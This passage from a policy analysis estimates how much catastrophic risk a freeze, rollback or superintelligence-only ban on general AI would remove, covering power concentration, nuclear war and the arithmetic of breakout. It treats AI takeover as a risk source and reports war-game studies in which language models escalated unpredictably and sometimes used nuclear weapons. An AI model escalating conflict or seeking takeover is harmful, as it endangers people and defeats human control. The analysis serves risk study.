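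The comparison has weaknesses. Scher and colleagues list mass surveillance, propaganda and police oppression among the ways AI could concentrate power, but the agreement they propose would leave much of the technology for all three legal. Rivalry between the two governments would not protect citizens if both agreed to ignore each other's repression. The authority's reach would also grow over the decades as training became cheaper. If it ran a supervised general-AI project to estimate what a secret team could achieve, it alone would have access to the only legal research of that kind.

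Plan A is another alternative to a ban, besides the current path. Companies would publish their algorithms, which would make it harder for any of them to gain sole control. But it would still allow far more capable systems to exist, so a government that seized the data centres would gain much more than it could under a ban. The MIRI claim is plausible if the alternative to a ban is an unregulated race, but nobody has shown that it holds if the alternative is supervised development.

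Some safeguards would have few drawbacks. Negotiators could limit inspections to chips and training records, let courts review any restriction on a researcher, and forbid the authority to train general systems itself. They could also add more countries to the council, though decisions would take longer.

### How much of the risk the ban covers

The table divides the risk of concentrated power into four routes and assumes that everyone complies with the ban. The weights and coverage figures are judgments.

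| Route to concentrated power | Weight | Coverage of a freeze | Coverage of a rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive control of far more capable general AI | 30% | 95% | 95% |
| Machines replace soldiers and police | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Surveillance and persuasion keep rulers in power | 25% | 10% | 30% |
| AI replaces officials and other workers | 15% | 40% | 80% |
| All routes | 100% | 40% | 54% |

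A ban on only superintelligence would do much less, because a company could still run huge numbers of human-level systems. If it covered half of the first route and nothing else, its coverage would be 15%.

The earlier range of 30% to 70% still looks reasonable for gradual loss of influence. Suppose half of that risk comes from AI replacing human work in general and half from systems that pursue harmful incentives. If a freeze covers 60% of the first half and 10% of the second, it covers 35% of the total. A rollback that covers 90% of the first half and 30% of the second covers 60% of the total.

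The authority that enforces a freeze adds its own risk of concentrated power. If the baseline risk is 3%, a freeze with 40% coverage removes 1.2 percentage points. A 1.2% chance that the authority became a lasting tyranny would cancel that reduction. This margin is small, so limits on the authority's power are an important part of any agreement.

The result depends most on how much weight exclusive control is given. Someone who worries mainly about existing dictatorships becoming permanent might give it 10%, which lowers coverage to 24% for a freeze and 42% for a rollback. Someone who worries mainly about an AI company or its government might give it 50%, which raises coverage to 56% for a freeze and 66% for a rollback. A range of 25% to 65% is therefore more reasonable than the earlier 20% to 50%. For a reader who spreads the risk evenly over the five sources, the new range raises the headline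 reduction from 34–62% to 35–65%.

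## War between states armed with narrow superhuman systems

AI could cause a catastrophic war by weakening the fear of retaliation that restrains nuclear powers. Narrow systems might help one state find or disable another's nuclear weapons, or make a crisis unfold too quickly for leaders to think it through. A ban on general AI would leave most of these systems legal, although it would remove one new motive for war.

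### Forces that survive a first strike

Nuclear deterrence rests on "second-strike capability", a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still launch a devastating retaliation. As long as both sides have it, attacking first is suicidal. The total number of warheads therefore matters less than the number that would survive an attack. The United States spreads its weapons across silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China do the same and also move missiles around on large trucks. Britain relies on submarines alone.

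In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy a rival's whole arsenal at once, cut its leaders off from their forces, or build missile defences that stop any surviving missiles.

Destroying a whole arsenal takes near-perfect accuracy. Suppose a state has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each submarine and a 99% chance for each launcher. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only a 22% chance of destroying everything. One surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. The chances might not be independent, since a single flaw could expose a whole fleet, but the attacker could not test the plan beforehand.

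### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are hard to find because radar barely penetrates seawater and the ocean is vast and noisy. AI could help find them by combining sonar, magnetic measurements and satellite images of the faint wakes they leave.

In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) nevertheless expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. No algorithm can recover a signal that is lost in noise, and a defender can also use jamming and decoys. Better sensors help the defender more than the attacker, because they are easier to install and maintain near home, where Russian and Chinese missile submarines patrol. American submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean to hide in.

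This advantage may disappear temporarily if one side adapts slowly. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough for a disarming strike. A navy could also threaten a rival's deterrent by accident, because a system used to find attack submarines may also find missile submarines in the same waters.

AI seems better suited to finding mobile missile launchers, since the task is to recognise a known vehicle in a huge number of images. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) modelled how a state might track them with several kinds of sensor, including radar satellites. He found that simple changes in how crews operate can keep the launchers safe today, and that earlier studies had assumed crews would operate them badly. Defenders can also hang netting over roads, build decoys or drive faster, all without advanced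 AI.

### Stopping missiles and disabling command networks

Missile defence is difficult because the defender has under half an hour to detect, track and hit objects travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but rivals control how their decoys look during tests and could use those tests to mislead it.

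Most interceptors in orbit are also over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) uses the share within reach to calculate how many a country would need. If that share is one in 20, each extra missile that a rival launches from the same area at the same time requires 20 more interceptors. At $10 million per interceptor, the defender must spend $200 million to counter a $1 million missile. Even at $100,000 per interceptor, it must spend $2 million. The defender needs fewer interceptors if it has already destroyed most of the rival's missiles on the ground.

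An attack on command networks would have to disable many systems at once, and the American network alone has more than 150. Some states also have command bunkers 700 metres underground. Britain's submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case the country is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken these networks, and the hardest to assess. As with cyber misuse, a ban would help somewhat by stopping general hacking agents from improving, but flaw-finding programs would stay legal.

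### Cheaper weapons through automated engineering

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a disarming strike has been impractical mainly because of its cost. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. A leading state could then afford dense networks of radar satellites, swarms of underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors, while its rivals still paid the old prices.

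Pimpale's figures for two rocket companies support a smaller saving. Research and administration make up roughly half to 70% of their spending, so eliminating both would make their products only two to three times cheaper. The rest of a tenfold saving would have to come from production and parts. Pimpale expects some savings there, because engineers also do much of the work in production and testing. He also expects larger savings on military products.

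The AI needed for this would have to replace mechanical, electrical and software engineers, as well as lawyers and accountants. That would make it a general system, which a narrow-only regime would ban. A freeze would leave today's models available for some of this work but prevent most of the saving.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, similarly suggests that general models may change the military balance more than specialised ones. It gives a hypothetical example in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, so that by 2040 navies face a century's worth of advances. If a ban prevented such a jump, defenders would have more time to develop the countermeasures that Stefanick and MacDonald rely on.

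### Why a mistaken belief is dangerous

A tracking system can cause a war even if it does not work. An overconfident leader might attack, and a frightened one might prepare to launch before the enemy's missiles arrive. A 2018 RAND report, quoted in Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), warned that such a system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". It added that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that works.

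Suppose a state feared losing its missiles in a first strike and decided to launch on warning. If it had one serious false alarm a decade, and its leaders had a 2% chance of acting on each, its chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake would be about 4% over 20 years. A state confident enough in its missiles' survival to wait for an explosion would avoid nearly all of that risk.

Nuclear powers already act on such fears. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reports growing concern among Chinese strategists about the vulnerability of their forces. But according to a workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research (2026), leaders in Moscow and Beijing think the balance is moving in their favour because they have spent more than a decade modernising their arsenals. Expanding an arsenal may therefore calm the weaker side, though it also leaves more weapons to use if deterrence fails.

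### Escalation at machine speed

Automated systems could also turn a small clash into a war before anyone decides to fight one. Suppose the armed drones of two rival states meet 1,000 times a year, and one meeting in 10,000 leads to an exchange of fire that nobody can stop in time. This would happen about once a decade. Such an incident would become a catastrophe only if later decisions, by people or machines, escalated it.

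Trading programs already react to each other in financial markets. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars of market value within minutes, according to War on the Rocks. Prices recovered most of their losses the same day, partly because an exchange automatically paused trading for a few seconds, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. States at war have no shared authority that can pause the fighting, and deaths can't be reversed. However, armies have no reason to let weapons interact as freely as trading programs do, and they can require human approval before a weapon fires.

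War games with language models are weaker evidence. In 2024, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues let language models control eight imaginary countries. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested newer models in simulated nuclear crises and found sophisticated reasoning, which does not necessarily make a model cautious.

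The models in these games faced no real consequences, and no government is known to have given a model such authority. They were also general systems. A narrow targeting program cannot decide to go to war, but it can give bad advice to the people who make that decision. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise. The same year, a Soviet officer correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false.

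Better software might prevent some of these errors. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), CNA lists shorter decision times and unpredictable interactions between AI systems among the dangers, but also expects AI to help make nuclear forces safer and more likely to survive an attack.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement includes no way to verify compliance and does not cover the systems that inform the decision. A leader could keep formal control but have only a few minutes to accept or reject a program's warning.

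### Attacking a rival close to superintelligence

A ban would do most to prevent a war over superintelligence itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power could safely let a rival build it first. A rival that lost control of the system would put everyone in danger, and one that kept control might be able to dominate every other state.

Threatened states would therefore try to disable the project. Hendrycks and colleagues describe responses that escalate from spying and secret sabotage to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider war. They cite two precedents: Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

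They hope the threat of sabotage will keep the peace by discouraging states from racing, and they think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. But a state might misread a cyberattack as the start of a larger one, or retaliate for a destroyed data centre. Pruet and colleagues add that the temptation to attack depends on how suddenly AI improves. A state that expects to fall behind gradually has little reason to start a war, but one that expects a rival to gain a sudden, decisive advantage may prefer to fight first.

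If every state obeyed a ban on general AI, none would have a project close to superintelligence for others to attack. Strikes to enforce the ban would replace some of this danger, but they count as risk added by the ban.

### The military race that stays legal

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would honour a voluntary halt, because armed forces want many of the capabilities it would forbid, such as hacking and autonomous operation. If a ban left narrow systems legal, armed forces could still seek those capabilities in them.

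Naval history suggests that banning general AI would lead states to compete in narrow military systems instead. After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, the signatories competed in building large cruisers, which it restricted much less. A ban on general AI could similarly shift companies and engineers who now work on it to narrow military systems. Pruet and colleagues put private AI investment in the United States at over $100 billion in 2024, and the Defense Department's budget for research, development and testing at about $140 billion in 2025. If a tenth of that private investment moved to military AI, it would equal about 7% of that budget.

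The money might go to medicine or logistics instead, and states that no longer feared a rival's superintelligence might feel less need to arm. Some military AI would also not weaken deterrence. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends using AI for purposes including deception and cyber resilience, both of which can also help a state protect its nuclear forces.

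Governments could also limit the most dangerous narrow systems directly, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defences. Pimpale suggests caps on satellite networks and interceptors but notes that a state with a large AI lead would have no reason to accept them. A ban on general AI would keep such leads smaller, which might make these limits easier to negotiate.

### How much of the war risk the ban covers

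The table divides AI-related war risk into four routes and assumes full compliance. The weights and coverage figures are judgments.

| Route to war | Weight | Coverage of a freeze | Coverage of a rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state attacks a rival close to superintelligence | 25% | 90% | 90% |
| General AI makes the weapons for a disarming strike affordable | 15% | 80% | 90% |
| Specialist systems expose nuclear forces, or seem to | 35% | 0% | 0% |
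| Automated systems escalate a crisis | 25% | 0% | 15% |
| All routes | 100% | 35% | 40% |

The third route has zero coverage on the assumption that two effects cancel out. The ban stops general hacking agents from improving, but it also moves some investment into specialist military systems. If more investment moved and raised the risk from that route by 30%, a freeze would cover only 24% of the total risk.

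The weights given to the four routes matter more. Someone who worries mainly about existing nuclear rivalries might give the first two routes 10% each, the third 50% and the fourth 30%. If the ban raised the third risk by 15%, a freeze would cover about 10% of the total. Someone who thinks a race to superintelligence is the likeliest cause of war might give the first route 40% and the others 20% each, and a freeze would then cover 52%. A range of 10% to 50% is therefore more reasonable than the earlier 10% to 30%, which underweighted wars over superintelligence.

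A ban on only superintelligence would cover less, because general models just below the limit could still alarm a rival and help design weapons. If it covered 60% of the first route and nothing else, its coverage would be 15%.

RAND researchers identified six ways AI could cause a major war but think it probably won't. If they're right, a ban would prevent few wars, whichever systems it covered. The wider range matters most to someone who attributes 70% of AI risk to war. For them, the report's high estimate of how much risk a ban would remove rises from 45% to 59%.

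## Net risk removed under different assumptions

Suppose AI carries 10 percentage points of catastrophic risk over 20 years: 5 from takeover, 2 from misuse, 2 from concentration of power and 1 from war. If a ban's coverage of those sources is 0.95, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, perfect compliance removes

5 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.3 = 6.85 points,

or about 69% of the total. If 70% of that reduction survives breakout, 4.8 points remain. Enforcement might add half a point of risk, which brings the net reduction to 4.3 points, or 43%.

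### The calculation with the estimated ranges

The round numbers above differ somewhat from the ranges that the evidence on each source of risk supports. The middle column of the next table describes a freeze. The favourable figures for misuse, concentration of power and gradual loss of influence mostly require a rollback.

| Input | Unfavourable | Middle | Favourable | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
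| Coverage of takeover | 90% | 95% | 100% | Judgement about what a takeover requires |
| Coverage of misuse | 20% | 38% | 60% | A laboratory trial, plus guesses about future models |
| Coverage of concentrated power | 25% | 40% | 65% | Judgement |
| Coverage of gradual loss of influence | 30% | 35% | 70% | Judgement |
| Coverage of war | 10% | 35% | 50% | Judgement |
| Yearly breakout through legal systems | 3% | 1.5% | 0.5% | Measured efficiency trends, plus a guessed danger level |
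| Yearly open failure | 4% | 3% | 2% | Seven arms treaties |
| Yearly secret breakout | 1.2% | 0.13% | About 0% | Four past weapons programmes, plus guesses |
| Added risk over 20 years, in points | 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.02 | Almost entirely guesses |

The three middle breakout rates add up to about 4.6% a year, so the ban has a 39% chance of lasting 20 years. If risk builds up evenly, the share that survives breakout is the average fraction of the period for which the ban is in force:

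e = (1 − S) / (−ln S),

where S is the chance that the ban lasts the whole period. With S at 0.39, e is 0.65. The favourable rates give 0.78 and the unfavourable ones 0.48.

Gradual loss of influence can have its own row if it takes one of the two points assigned to concentration of power.

| Source | Baseline risk | Coverage | Removed with full compliance | Removed after breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
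| Takeover | 5 | 95% | 4.75 | 3.09 |
| Misuse | 2 | 38% | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Concentration of power | 1 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Gradual loss of influence | 1 | 35% | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| War | 1 | 35% | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 66% | 6.61 | 4.30 |

The ban removes 3.8 points of risk, or 38% of the baseline, after subtracting 0.5 points of added risk. Takeover accounts for over 70% of the reduction, although it is only half of the baseline risk.

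The assumed breakout rate may be a little low. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman's critique of Plan A, reports that the plan's authors see roughly a 48% chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. That is about 6% a year, which would lower the net reduction to 32%. Plan A is a different agreement, though, and an impaired agreement might still prevent some of the risk.

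### Readers who place the risk elsewhere

Putting 9 of the 10 points of risk in takeover gives a much higher result. If the last point is split evenly among misuse, concentration of power and war, and the other settings match the opening example, full compliance removes 8.95 points. Accounting for breakout and added risk lowers the reduction to 5.8 points, or 58% of the total risk. Scher and colleagues would presumably accept a similar division.

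Another reader might assign 4 points to misuse, 3 to concentration of power and 1 to each of the other sources. In the simpler calculation, the point for gradual loss of influence goes back into concentration of power.

| Where the risk lies | Opening example's settings | Middle estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Half in takeover | 43% | 38% |
| Nine tenths in takeover | 58% | 53% |
| Most in misuse and concentration of power | 29% | 23% |

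The last reader's benefit is also the easiest to cancel. That would take 2.8 points of added risk, compared with 5.8 points for the reader who worries mainly about takeover.

### Which input matters most

The table below changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values, where the net reduction is 38%.

| What changes | Unfavourable | Favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Added risk | −3% | 43% |
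| Where the risk lies | 23% | 53% |
| Yearly chance of breakout | 27% | 47% |
| All five coverage figures together | 31% | 47% |
| Coverage of misuse alone | 36% | 41% |
| Coverage of takeover alone | 36% | 40% |

Added risk is the input that affects the result most and has the least evidence behind it. Its unfavourable value is based on the most pessimistic figure for every step towards a war over enforcement. If the pessimistic figure were used only for the last step, from an attack to a catastrophic war, the added risk would be about 1.5 points and the net reduction 28%.

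The division of the baseline comes next. Better coverage estimates would help less than one might expect, because the most important one, for takeover, is already close to its maximum.

The net risk removed is −19% if every input takes its unfavourable value and 63% if every input takes its favourable value. Both results are unlikely, because all nine estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction. But some of the inputs are correlated. For example, a ban that governments distrust would probably be easier to break and more dangerous to enforce.

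### Three versions of the ban

A superintelligence-only ban is the hardest to evaluate, because its coverage of takeover risk depends on how dangerous general AI becomes just below the limit. A guess of 60% coverage allows for legal systems that can run as many copies and do AI research. The ban might cover 10% of the risk from misuse, 15% from concentrated power, 5% from gradual loss of influence and 15% from war. Breakout would also be more likely. If legal models can help design their successors, a breakout rate of 10% a year seems reasonable, and at that rate only 42% of the reduction would remain.

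| Version | Removed with full compliance | Share that survives breakout | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence-only ban | 36% | 42% | 10% |
| Freeze | 66% | 65% | 38% |
| Rollback, as durable as a freeze | 72% | 65% | 42% |
| Rollback with 1 point more open failure a year | 72% | 59% | 38% |

If the superintelligence-only ban covered between 40% and 80% of takeover risk, it would remove a net 6% to 14% of catastrophic risk. The freeze would remove clearly more throughout that range.

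A rollback has only a small advantage over a freeze, and the advantage disappears if the yearly chance of open failure rises from 3% to 4%. Such a rise seems quite possible, because politicians could win votes by promising to bring back the systems people had lost. The advantage is larger for someone who worries mostly about misuse or concentration of power, but only if the rollback lasts.

### Bans of 5, 20 and 50 years

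A longer ban is useful only while governments keep it. At a breakout rate of 4.6% a year, a ban planned for 50 years lasts 19 years on average, only six more than a ban planned for 20. Even a treaty of unlimited duration, such as the draft in *Article XV* of If Anyone Builds It, would last 21 years on average at that rate.

The table below also shows what happens to takeover risk after the ban ends and companies build general AI. It covers two cases, one where safety research achieves nothing and one where it makes later development 3% less dangerous for each year of the ban. Both cases scale the enforcement risk to the ban's length.

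| Planned length | Average years in force | Total risk removed in the first 20 years | Long-run takeover risk removed, no learning | Long-run takeover risk removed, 3% learning a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.5 | 13% | −0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| 20 years | 13 | 38% | −0.6 points | 0.9 points |
| 50 years | 19 | 38% | −1.0 points | 0.9 points |

If research during a ban does not make later development safer, every ban slightly increases risk in the long run, because it only postpones takeover risk and adds enforcement risk. If research makes later development 3% less dangerous each year, the 50-year ban does no better than the 20-year one, because the extra years of research also allow more chances for a war over violations. At 10% a year, the three bans would remove about 1.6, 2.6 and 2.4 percentage points of risk.

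Nobody knows the true rate of learning, and a narrow-only regime might lower it. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) quote Daniel Kokotajlo as doubting that a decade would be enough to solve alignment "if it was only humans doing the research". He thinks a few years might suffice with a billion trustworthy, human-level AI researchers, but the ban would forbid those general systems. But safety researchers may get very little time without an agreement. Kokotajlo asked an audience of about 100 people, some 40% of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its research and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), a Hungarian press account, the typical answers were three months and a third of that lead. This would give safety researchers one month, compared with 13 years for the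 average 20-year ban.

There are other reasons to doubt that 50 years would be better. Assuming a constant breakout rate over that period is optimistic, because training gets cheaper. Astral Codex Ten also predicts that after decades of delay, rather than centuries, the dangers AI might have reduced would outweigh the shrinking danger from AI. The post cites the nuclear deal with Iran, which it says barely lasted two years, as a warning against planning on 50.

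### When the ban removes nothing

Starting from the middle estimates, several changes would each bring the net reduction to about zero.

- Added risk reaches 4.3 points. This needs close to the most pessimistic figures for a war over enforcement, or a smaller chance of war together with a serious chance that the enforcing authority becomes a tyranny.
- The total baseline risk is only about 1.2 points and the added risk is still 0.5. People who think AI is fairly safe therefore have a consistent reason to oppose a ban, though governments that shared their view would probably not go to war over a violation.
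- Takeover risk after a breakout is 3.3 times as high as it would have been without a ban. If it is twice as high, the net reduction is 21%.
- The alternative is strict regulation. Suppose regulation lowers takeover risk from 5 points to 2.7, as in the AI Futures Project's example, and also cuts the other sources by 30%. The total is then 6.2 points, the same as under the ban.

Stored computing power makes the third condition a real possibility. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo proposes destroying the data centres built since the agreement if the agreement collapses. But that could help bring about the first condition. Friedman objects that vulnerable data centres give each side a reason to seize or sabotage the other's first, or to destroy them during a false alarm. Limiting the number of chips from the start would avoid both problems.

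### Published estimates for other plans

Most published estimates of how much risk coordination could remove are higher than 38%. Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk are about 90% lower with a ten-year programme and strong international cooperation than with almost no safety effort. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause reduces the probability of catastrophe by 59% to 80%, depending on how much of the safety research remains useful. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo thinks AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions, and that he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A. Taken at face value, that is a reduction of at least 70%.

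None of these figures is an estimate for a regime that allows only narrow systems. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo judge plans in which people eventually build very powerful general AI, so their figures include the danger of building it and the benefit of earlier safety work. The 38% covers only 20 years. Greenblatt's figures also assume that cooperation succeeds, and they concern only takeover, the source of risk that a ban addresses best. A freeze with full compliance would remove 95% of takeover risk, close to his nine tenths. Gan's result depends on an assumed effect of moving computing power into safety research, and a ban would not necessarily move it there.

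Estimates from the same group can measure different things. Qubit reports that the AI Futures Project puts the chance of literal extinction from misaligned AI at 10% to 30%. Kokotajlo's 15% for Plan A is the chance of "total catastrophe", which presumably includes disasters that some people survive, so we can't compare the two figures to work out how much risk the plan removes.

Estimates that are easier to compare may take some time. Larsen writes that nobody has publicly worked through any rival proposal in as much depth as Plan A, which makes the trade-offs between them hard to assess. To be useful here, forecasts would have to give the probability of the same outcome by the same date, with and without a freeze.

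### Whether the arithmetic gives false precision

One objection is that multiplying guesses only makes them look scientific. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) points out that there is little empirical evidence on which to base estimates of AI catastrophe. He accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available, but says analysts need not express it only as probabilities.

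As the objection says, the 38% is too uncertain to distinguish from 30% or 45%, and a new treaty collapse or laboratory trial could move it outside that range. The arithmetic is more useful for comparing options that share the same uncertain inputs. A freeze removes more risk than a superintelligence-only ban whether breakout is common or rare, because the weaker ban covers less of every source of risk and is easier to erode. To decide whether a freeze reduces risk at all, someone who accepts the other figures only needs to judge whether the possibility of a war over enforcement adds more than the break-even 4.3 points.

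Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that the spread of risk around a central estimate matters at least as much as the estimate itself. Many models of catastrophe multiply the values for several steps, so most combinations of plausible values give a low risk and a few give a very high one. Added risk is the product of three such steps. If the low, middle and high values for each step are equally likely, the average over all 27 combinations is 0.9 points, although 18 of them fall below it. Using this average instead of the middle estimate of 0.5 lowers the net reduction from 38% to 34%.

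The baseline risk may be even more uncertain. Suppose a reader thinks the total risk is equally likely to be 1 point or 19. The average is still 10, and the ban still removes 3.8 points on average. But for this reader there is an even chance that the ban slightly increases the risk, because it removes 7.7 points only if the total is 19.
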